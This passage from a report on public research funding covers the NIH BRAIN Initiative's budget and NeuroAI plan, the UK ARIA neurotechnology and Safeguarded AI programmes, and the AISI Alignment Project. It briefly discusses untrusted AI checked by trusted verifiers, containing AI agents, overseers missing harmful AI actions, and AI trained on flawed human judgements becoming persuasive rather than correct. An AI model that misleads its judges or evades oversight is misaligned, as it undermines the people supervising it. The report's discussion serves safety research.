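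The 2026 budget was about a third larger than the previous year's. Almost all of the increase was a payment that the 2016 law had already scheduled, and Congress chose to add only $4 million.

Without the Cures Act money, the $429 million budget would fall by $195 million, or about 45%, if base funding didn't change. It would then be about a third of its 2023 level.

### What Congress has done for 2027

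Supporters had expected the fall in funding. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million for fiscal 2027. That would restore base funding to its 2022 level, exactly double the current level.

The House of Representatives has so far offered much less. In June 2026, its appropriations committee approved a bill that would give the whole NIH $47.3 billion, 0.2% more than in 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The committee rejected President Trump's request to cut the agency to $42 billion. But the bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats.

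Nine of the ten institutes and centres that supply the initiative's base funding would receive the same amount as in 2026. The tenth, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, would get an extra $62 million. Even if all of that went to the BRAIN Initiative, its budget would be $296 million, 31% less than in 2026. Congress could tell the institutes to give the initiative a larger share of their budgets, but they would have to take the money from other research, much of it also on the brain.

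The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. It proposes a $500 million increase for the NIH, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). This increase would make it easier to protect the BRAIN Initiative, but replacing the lost Cures Act money would take 39% of it, and researchers in every other field of medicine will want a share.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a final budget, and temporary funding expires on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. The initiative's budget could still fall by almost half, or hardly at all.

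The timing of NIH payments matters to researchers as well as the total. The NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time, but it now pays for more of them in full at the start. Suppose it has $10 million for new five-year grants that each cost $500,000 a year. It can start 20 grants if it pays only for the first year, but only four if it pays for all five years at once. Paying in full gives the researchers who win grants more secure funding and leaves the NIH with fewer bills in later years, but many more applicants get nothing in the meantime. The Transmitter reports that this policy contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025.

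### The tools that safety proposals rely on

Mineault and colleagues credit the BRAIN Initiative with making the proposals in their 2024 roadmap possible. Several of those proposals need data that no single laboratory could collect, and the initiative has spent a decade paying large groups to collect it.

The initiative's best-known products are *cell atlases*, which list the types of cell in a brain and where each is found. Scientists identify the types mainly by which genes each cell uses. More than 250 researchers worked on the first comprehensive atlases, and a successor network is extending them. This effort produced the 2023 study that Adam Marblestone cites as a sign that evolution stored detailed instructions in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The NIH funded the work to understand brain disorders, but the study is also one of the main pieces of evidence for studying reward circuits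 to make AI safer.

Cell atlases also make connectomes more useful. A wiring diagram may show that one neuron connects to another but not whether it excites the second neuron, inhibits it or changes how it learns. If scientists can match each neuron in the diagram to a type in an atlas, they can often make a good guess at its effect.

The initiative also develops tools for recording and controlling brain activity. Brain Behavior Quantification and Synchronization, a programme that started in 2023, funds standard ways to measure animal and human behaviour and synchronize the measurements with brain recordings. This work is close to one of the five big targets set by Mineault and colleagues, recording natural behaviour. Building an embodied digital twin requires both kinds of data, recorded at the same time.

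Another programme makes genetic tools that target only chosen types of cell. These could be important for safety research because scientists can use a map only to form a hypothesis about what a reward circuit does. To test it, they have to switch the circuit on or off in a living animal and see, for example, whether the animal stops caring for its young.

Researchers have deposited nearly 12 petabytes of data from this work in nine public archives, and some datasets exceed 300 terabytes. The archives use common file formats, but they aren't connected, so a researcher who wants to compare a cell's genes with its wiring may have to search several of them and convert the results. The NIH admits that scientists spend more time preparing data than making discoveries with it.

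### BRAIN CONNECTS

BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales) is the part of the initiative closest to E11 Bio's work. In September 2023, the NIH announced the program's first eleven grants, worth $150 million over five years. The long-term aim is to map the connections of whole brains in several species, from single synapses to the long nerve fibers that join distant regions.

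BRAIN CONNECTS averages $30 million a year, the same amount Marblestone and Payne want for their five connectomes, but it divides the money among teams trying different methods. This is slower than giving everything to one organization, though it is safer when nobody knows which method will work on a whole brain. It also keeps inventors from deciding whether their own method deserves the money.

Harvard University leads the best-known project, with partners including Princeton University and Google. The team is using electron microscopy to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain around the hippocampus, which is 2% of the whole brain. The budget is about $33 million over five years, mostly from the NIH.

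At $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would cost $1.65 billion. That is far below the usual estimate of $10 billion, but more than 16 times E11's target of $100 million. The comparison is rough because the Harvard team's budget includes the one-time expense of developing the method and may not include all the proofreading that a finished connectome requires.

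The hippocampus is a natural choice for a health agency, but Steven Byrnes and Andrew Payne would learn more about social instincts from the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Harvard project could still help them, because a method that works on 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus should work on the same volume elsewhere in the brain.

BRAIN CONNECTS accounts for about 7% of the initiative's 2026 budget. If the budget fell to $234 million and the NIH kept the programme at its planned size, the share would rise to about 13%. The NIH has said it wants to sustain BRAIN CONNECTS, the cell atlases and the genetic tools. To do that with a much smaller budget, it would have to cut more deeply elsewhere, probably from the smaller grants that individual laboratories use to try new ideas.

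### The NeuroAI plan

The NIH's plans for the next decade, dated August 2025, have four parts: connecting the data archives, developing treatments that act on specific brain circuits, speeding up research on human brains, and NeuroAI.

The NIH wants this work to benefit neuroscience and AI alike. The plan has three scientific priorities:

- **Models that explain the brain.** Researchers would build computer models that show how biological mechanisms produce movement, thought and emotion. The models should be possible to interpret, and being true to biology matters more than high scores on benchmarks.
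- **Machines that learn efficiently.** Researchers would develop *neuromorphic* hardware, meaning chips that process information somewhat as neurons do, so that medical devices can adapt to each patient and use little power.
- **Brains with bodies.** Researchers would study how intelligence depends on the body and its surroundings, and build models that include all three.

For the first two years, the NIH planned to support many small efforts with seed grants, which are small awards for early ideas, and extra money for scientists who already have BRAIN grants. It would also run data challenges, in which teams compete to model a released dataset. The challenges would start in 2026 and cover topics including how the brain learns. In years three to five, panels would pick the best approaches by how well they match biology, how little energy they use, whether they can scale up, and whether they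 might help patients. In years six to ten, the NIH would put larger sums into the chosen approaches, with an emphasis on health.

This is a sensible way to enter an uncertain field, because it doesn't commit much money before anyone knows what works. But the plan gives no budget, even for the cloud computing, shared software and online forums it discusses. The NIH had already postponed one meeting, meant to coordinate NeuroAI work with other US agencies, until its budget became clearer.

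#### Is AI safety one of the aims?

None of the plan's goals is to make advanced AI systems safer. Its ethics section mentions safety, but this refers to patients and people who use the technology. For instance, an implant that learns from its user's brain might behave differently after a year, and regulators don't yet have a clear way to approve such a device. The plan also deals with privacy, fairness and consent, but a company could solve all these problems and still build an AI that pursues the wrong goal.

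Some of the planned research could nevertheless serve the three aims in the 2024 roadmap. Systems that adapt to unfamiliar conditions might be more robust. The NIH also mentions the benefits of interpretability in brain-like AI, which is close to what Mineault and colleagues call assurance. Less of the research bears on specification, the problem of giving AI the right goals. The most relevant part is the hope of explaining emotion, which could lead researchers to the circuits that make people care about each other. Psychiatrists would want to understand those circuits too, so the interests of medicine and AI safety could overlap a good deal here.

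Other parts of the plan concern AI capabilities. Like Astera and Flourish, the NIH criticizes current AI for adapting poorly and using far more power than the brain. An efficient system that keeps learning would be useful in a brain pacemaker, but it could also be used in an AI that is hard to monitor.

The NIH's assessment of the plan's risks covers the difficulty of turning biology into engineering, the danger of narrowing the research too early, and threats to the privacy of brain data. It omits the possibility that the research will advance general-purpose AI. That is understandable because the agency's job is health, and its preference for medical usefulness over performance should steer some of the money away from general-purpose AI. But an algorithm for learning quickly from a patient's brain may work just as well on other data, and NIH-funded researchers normally publish their results.

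### What can the NIH add to industry's spending?

The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, doubts the initiative can do much that is new in NeuroAI when industry is already investing so heavily. He is probably right about building AI models. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors for GPT-6 Astra, while Enigma, one of the larger academic projects, was using 128. The NIH couldn't catch up even by spending its whole BRAIN budget on computing, let alone by awarding seed grants.

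The NIH can contribute more by funding public brain data, which companies have little reason to produce. It can keep data archives running for decades, fund monkey and patient studies that need hospitals and ethical review, and require researchers to share their data.

The NIH argues that its NeuroAI work would differ from industry's because it aims to understand mechanisms and improve health. That is a fair distinction, but it will matter to AI developers only if they want to know how the brain works rather than just copy what it does, and so far most have built their systems without that knowledge.

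The plan to connect the data archives may be more valuable for AI safety than the NeuroAI plan. In the first two years, the NIH wants to agree on common descriptions for the data and let researchers search all the archives at once. It hopes to have linked cell types, wiring and behaviour across species by the fifth year, and to have added an AI-powered search by the tenth. Patrick Mineault wants open atlases that AI agents can explore, and the linked archives would come close to providing one. An agent could look for a type of cell that is common in the brains of highly social animals, then check what it connects to and when it is active.

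The schedule looks slow given the progress of AI. AI agents can already write software to convert and combine datasets, so some of what the NIH planned for the 2030s could probably happen much sooner. But agents can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as an animal's age or the exact time a stimulus appeared, so the common standards are worth funding first.

#### Doubts about whether it will happen

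Other neuroscientists question whether the NIH can carry out any of these plans. Joshua Sanes of Harvard guesses that the United States won't achieve the goals within ten years if current politics continue. Eve Marder of Brandeis University told The Transmitter that planning a decade ahead may be wasted effort when researchers don't know what will happen to their funding next year. Many researchers are struggling to keep their laboratories open.

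The initiative has also lost leaders. The directors of the National Institute of Mental Health and the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke run it together. The Trump administration removed Walter Koroshetz, the director of the neurological institute, around the end of 2025. By then, the mental health institute had been without a permanent director since June 2024.

The plan itself is part of the problem. Outside neuroscientists chaired the discussions for two earlier reports on the initiative's future. This time John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN office at the NIH, asked about 100 people who work for the initiative to "dream big", then showed the results to outside researchers. Movshon calls the document thoughtful and scientifically reasonable, but so vague about methods that it "doesn't give you something to argue with". The vagueness is a particular weakness in the NeuroAI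 part, because if the NIH doesn't say what a successful brain-like AI would be able to do, nobody can tell in 2035 whether the money was well spent.

Ngai says that the work will continue at any level of funding, but that the budget will determine how much the initiative can attempt. The NeuroAI programme would be one of the easiest things to postpone, because it is new and few people depend on it.

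### How much of it is safety funding?

None of the $3.5 billion should count as AI safety funding. Congress provided it for health research, and the NIH judges applications by their scientific quality and their fit with its priorities. A scientist who applied to study the mouse hypothalamus because it controls hunger or parental care might well succeed, but would gain little by adding that the results could help align a superintelligence.

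Yet the initiative has probably done more for NeuroAI safety research than any of the private funders. Safety researchers can already use many of its atlases, recordings and genetic tools for free. Mineault and colleagues' statement that their proposals depended on the initiative is good evidence of this, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the NIH and some reason to emphasize the work that Amaranth paid for. Their statement shows that there would be far less to propose without the initiative, though not that the proposals will make AI safer.

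The same dependence makes a large cut worrying. A $195 million cut would exceed the average of $160 million a year that Astera plans to spend on neuroscience and AGI combined, and would be about twice what the Amaranth Foundation has granted since 2021. Private donors who care about AI safety therefore couldn't replace the lost money, even together. They would also be a poor substitute in some ways, because they tend to fund a few people they know, while the NIH supports hundreds of laboratories whose next useful discovery nobody can predict.

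Donors can do more by paying for small additions to research that the NIH already supports. A team recording from a mouse's visual cortex has already done the surgery, trained the animal and bought the microscope. Showing the mouse adversarial images for another hour would cost little by comparison, and would produce data that Mineault and colleagues say robustness research needs. A donor could also pay a BRAIN CONNECTS team to image a piece of hypothalamus once its main project is finished. Such arrangements depend on the NIH continuing to pay for the animals, equipment and staff.

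## The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. In 2022 Parliament passed the law that created it, and it has operated since 2023. Unlike the NIH, ARIA has an AI safety programme as well as brain programmes, but it runs them separately and for different reasons.

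### How ARIA chooses what to fund

ARIA hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as programme directors and gives each of them unusual freedom.

1. The director chooses a neglected area of research that seems ready for a breakthrough.
2. The director publishes a goal for a programme in that area. Reaching it should change what people think is possible, bring large social and economic benefits, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA.
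3. Outsiders comment on the plan, and ARIA invites proposals from universities, companies, nonprofits and hospitals.
4. The director selects the teams, sets milestones with them, and later moves money away from work that disappoints.

According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), universities won 38% of the research funding it awarded that year, and about 15% went to teams outside Britain. ARIA spent £152 million in total, five times the previous year's amount. By March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514 million, most of which it had yet to pay out, since it had spent only £145 million on research over the previous two years.

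Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, expects many projects to fail and thinks a well-understood failure is often the quickest way forward. ARIA's model allows fast decisions, and a director who is also a scientist can discuss a team's plans in detail. But one person's mistaken belief can shape a programme worth tens of millions of pounds, and because failure is normal, it is hard to tell whether a project failed through a bad choice or bad luck. Grove (2026) asked in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* how the agency could prove its worth while other public research funding was shrinking. ARIA has introduced annual reviews of its programmes, which should help, but it measures its success by how many lives and industries it transforms, which could take decades to judge.

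### Two programmes for the brain

Jacques Carolan, a physicist and neuroscientist, directs both of ARIA's brain programmes. Together the programmes have £119 million, about twice the budget of ARIA's AI safety programme.

| | Precision Neurotechnologies | Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £69 million over four years | £50 million over about five years |
| Goal | Read and change the activity of particular brain circuits, down to the type of cell | Get a working interface to the brain in under 30 minutes, without brain surgery |
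| Projects | 19 teams | £2–4 million each for the first three years |
| Stage | First technical results in 2026 | Main call for proposals closed in May 2026 |

Precision Neurotechnologies has four workstreams:

- *Non-invasive interfaces* use electric fields and sound to read or change brain activity without touching the brain.
- *Remote interfaces* use gene therapy or microscopic implants to make the brain respond better to fields from outside.
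- *Biological interfaces* use living engineered cells, such as transplanted neurons, to repair damaged pathways or connect the brain to a device.
- *Future adoption* studies what patients and doctors want from such technology and what might put them off.

In ARIA's *Exploring new frontiers in neurotech*, Carolan explains that he told applicants what the technology had to do, asked for their best ideas, and drew the three technical groups from themes he noticed among the strongest proposals. Some of the money goes abroad. NR Times' *Precision neurotechnologies programme to unlock cutting-edge brain-interfacing tech* (2025) reports that four research groups at Rice University in Texas won funding.

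The newer programme aims to get precise devices into large numbers of people, a problem the older one leaves open. In *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies*, Carolan imagines an injection that adjusts the brain's mood circuits for months, a nasal spray of cells that replace the neurons lost in Parkinson's disease, and a blood test that shows a psychiatrist what is happening in a patient's brain. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the main funding call, divides the work into devices that record, devices that stimulate, and devices that do both and adjust themselves. Teams will spend three years finding safe routes into the brain through the body's natural pathways. ARIA will then fund some of the teams for two more years to improve performance and collect the evidence they need before testing in people.

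ARIA's procurement plan (2026) sets aside £8.3 million for partners on prototypes and manufacturing and £1.3 million for work on public adoption. That leaves about £40 million for the interfaces themselves, enough for 10 to 20 projects at £2–4 million each. The actual number of projects should be lower because ARIA has to keep some money for the last two years.

ARIA is also paying for Meridial, Convergent Research's microscope project.

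### A hospital trial and a helmet

The best-known project is a £6.5 million trial of Forest 1, an ultrasound device from Forest Neurotech. A hospital trust in east London leads the trial, with the University of Plymouth and Forest as partners. Ultrasound passes poorly through bone, so the team is recruiting up to 30 people who already have a gap in their skull from surgery. The researchers will hold the device against the skin over the gap to measure activity across the brain and stimulate chosen areas, according to ARIA's *How we're funding world-leading research into new neurotechnologies* (2025).

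The trial mainly tests whether the device is safe and whether people can tolerate it. The researchers also want to build computer models of each person's responses and use them to work out how to improve that person's mood. Forest eventually hopes to put a version of the device under the skull. The study began in March 2025, with eight months for regulatory approval, and should end around August 2028. ARIA's June 2026 account of the programme's progress included no results from the trial.

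Sonalis Imaging, a company working with Imperial College London, is trying to measure brain activity without needing a gap in the skull. ARIA doesn't list the project's funding, but an equal share of the £69 million would be about £3.6 million. Sonalis relies on the *acoustoelectric effect*, in which sound slightly changes how well a material conducts electricity. Focusing ultrasound on one spot in the brain should make electrical activity there produce a faint signal that varies in time with the sound. Sensors on the head could then separate that signal from activity elsewhere, which ordinary scalp electrodes do badly.

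Carolan recruited geophysicists, who normally map what lies underground, to help with this. In ARIA's *Precision Neurotechnologies* (2026), an interview about the programme's first year, he says that Sonalis started from nothing and has already built a helmet and measured the effect in a tank. Measuring it in a living brain will be harder, because the signals are faint and the skull weakens and distorts the sound on its way in.

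Across the programme, Carolan sees early signs that researchers can control one type of brain cell without affecting others. He has become much more confident that teams can build tools to do this, but he doesn't yet have evidence from the programme that the tools are useful. He thinks early clinical studies of the programme's devices could happen within five years. He also believes, though he is not a neutral judge, that without ARIA much of this work would have come five to ten years later or not at all.

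### How better interfaces could help AI safety

ARIA funds this work to treat brain disorders. According to the programme's home page, *Precision Neurotechnologies*, one in six people in Britain has a neurological condition, and these conditions cost the National Health Service £4.4 billion a year. The titles of the founding documents, *Precision Neurotechnologies for Human Therapeutics* and *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies for Human Health*, also refer to treatment and health. ARIA's public descriptions of the programmes, its progress report and its 2026 funding call give medical reasons for the work, and none of them mentions AI safety. Where they mention AI, they describe it as a tool for making better devices.

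The Foresight Institute, by contrast, says in its own call for neurotechnology projects that it hopes the research will keep AI from developing "alien reasoning" and ground it in an understanding of human thought.

The 2024 roadmap provides the connection to AI safety. It called for better neural interfaces, including ultrasound, partly so that developers could fine-tune AI on brain data. The best recordings still require surgery, so an interface that healthy volunteers could wear like a hat would remove a major obstacle.

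How useful ARIA's devices would be depends on how fast they can read the brain. A psychiatrist choosing a treatment may need only one good measurement a month, which is why the newer programme counts a blood test as an interface. A blood test would be useless for studying how someone decides whether to tell a lie, which takes seconds. Forest's type of ultrasound imaging tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity. Sonalis's method would detect electrical activity directly. If it works in people, it would probably be more useful than anything else described here for training AI on brain data.

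ARIA's interest in stimulating the brain may prove more relevant to AI safety than its interest in recording from it. The newer programme's targets include the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain where doctors already use implanted electrodes to treat severe depression. It is also a central part of the reward circuits, which Steven Byrnes would rather study in humans than in other animals. A device that could reach this region without surgery would let scientists change its activity slightly in healthy people and see, for example, whether they became more or less generous. At present, researchers can do this directly only in the few patients who have electrodes for medical reasons.

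The AI safety work would need a second funder, because a team that relieves depression will have met ARIA's goal and would have no particular reason to run experiments on generosity or give AI developers its data. Patients' brain recordings are also private, and people who agreed to medical research haven't necessarily agreed to help train an AI system. A company might also use the same devices to record skilled people at work and train more capable AI on the recordings.

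### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and is based on mathematics rather than neuroscience. It started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, so its budget averages about £17 million a year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor to AI safety, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At the article's exchange rate, Safeguarded AI's average annual budget is nearly twice that.

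Its method is *formal verification*, which means proving that a system will behave as it should instead of only testing it. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid. Testing it in a million situations can't rule out a failure in the next one. To prove that it is safe, engineers need three things:

- a mathematical model of how the grid behaves;
- a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout;
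- a certificate, which is a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification.

A Lyapunov function, a classic kind of certificate, assigns a number to every state of the grid, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid is stable, the grid must settle down. Finding such a function can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI system can search for the function and a small, trusted program can check it.

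ARIA has changed the programme's aims a good deal. It originally hoped to convince the world that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI's output through once someone has proved it safe. It also planned to pay a team to train specialized AI to write the proofs. Ordinary AI models then improved so quickly that David Dalrymple, the director at the time, thought he would probably reject every applicant. He told ARIA (2025) that he hadn't considered cancelling the competition so close to its deadline until a colleague suggested stopping it immediately. ARIA cancelled it, which few public funders would do, and saved £18 million for other work.

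Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went towards free, open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together. The tools are supposed to help people secure software, hardware and infrastructure before someone uses AI to attack them.

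ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. The work on containing agents is AI safety research in the strict sense. The rest would mostly limit the damage a hostile or misused AI could do, without changing its goals.

A proof also holds only under its assumptions, so if the model of the grid leaves out a kind of storm, the guarantee doesn't cover that storm. Nobody has a mathematical definition of honesty or kindness, so it is much harder to prove that a chatbot will be a good adviser than that a controller will keep a grid stable. Ammann accepts that as AI writes more of the proofs, people will have to examine the specifications more carefully, and part of the budget funds work to help them do so.

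Brain research could in principle complement the mathematics, because formal verification can show that a system meets a specification but not that the specification is what people want. Byrnes and Adam Marblestone hope the study of reward circuits will help get the specification right. But the result they hope for is a way to give an AI good motives, and turning that into a statement a computer can check would take a further breakthrough.

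### The Alignment Project

ARIA also supports the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its other backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gives no figure for ARIA's. ARIA's support may be small, or it may partly consist of advice. ARIA's stated interest here is again in mathematics. Ammann said in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that she looked forward to working on rigorous assurances that would complement Safeguarded AI.

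More than 800 teams applied to the first round, and about one in 13 succeeded. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners in February 2026. The grants total £27 million, an average of around £450,000 each. The government promised another round for that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 and that other academic grants will follow.

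The fund does pay for cognitive science, the study of how people think. But AISI's research agenda for that field, *Cognitive Science*, concerns the people who supervise AI rather than the brain as a model for it. Developers train AI partly on human judgements of its answers, and those judgements are sometimes wrong. A person may prefer an answer because it sounds confident, or approve code without being able to tell whether it works. As AI becomes more expert than its judges, training on such mistakes could make it persuasive instead of correct.

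AISI wants researchers to find out, for instance, whether it helps to give more weight to judges who know when they are likely to be right, to let judges discuss a case before deciding, or to have two copies of an AI argue against each other. Boredom is another problem, because someone who checks thousands of harmless actions by an AI may miss a harmful one, much as airport security staff can miss a rare weapon.

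These experiments need volunteers and computers but no brain scanners, and they apply to the AI systems companies are building now. This makes them a cheaper and faster way for the study of the mind to contribute to AI safety than a connectome or a new neural interface. However, they improve human supervision without explaining where human values come from.

Neuroscientists aren't excluded. One of the fund's advisers, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, works in psychology and neural science. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, applicants could propose work outside the listed topics if it helped stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or from attempting them. Research on reward circuits could fit the second aim. Applicants would still have had to convince reviewers that their proposal was practical. A grant of at most £1 million could have paid for an experiment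 on existing brain data but not for much new equipment.

### Could the programmes meet?

ARIA funds both brain research and AI safety, but the two programmes have little else in common. Ammann's plan for the AI safety programme draws on psychology and economics to find out what people want from AI, but not on neuroscience. She earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, an organization that brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists, so she is more likely to know the arguments for NeuroAI safety research, but they are not part of the programme.

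Carolan's and Ammann's work would most naturally overlap in medical devices. Carolan's newer programme aims to develop implants that sense brain activity and adjust their own stimulation, and Ammann lists medical device controllers among the things her tools might verify. Engineers could probably prove that an implant's software never exceeds a set dose, because that depends only on the software. Proving that the implant never worsens a patient's depression would require a reliable mathematical model of mood, which doesn't exist.

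Such a project would be worthwhile, but it would protect patients from a device and wouldn't address the risks of advanced AI. A programme director would have to make AI safety a goal of ARIA's brain research. The agency's model makes this easier than at the NIH, where the work must serve health. A director could start with a small grant to test whether brain recordings reveal anything about human motives that AI developers can't learn more cheaply by asking people. If they did, Carolan's teams would already be building some of the equipment for a larger study.
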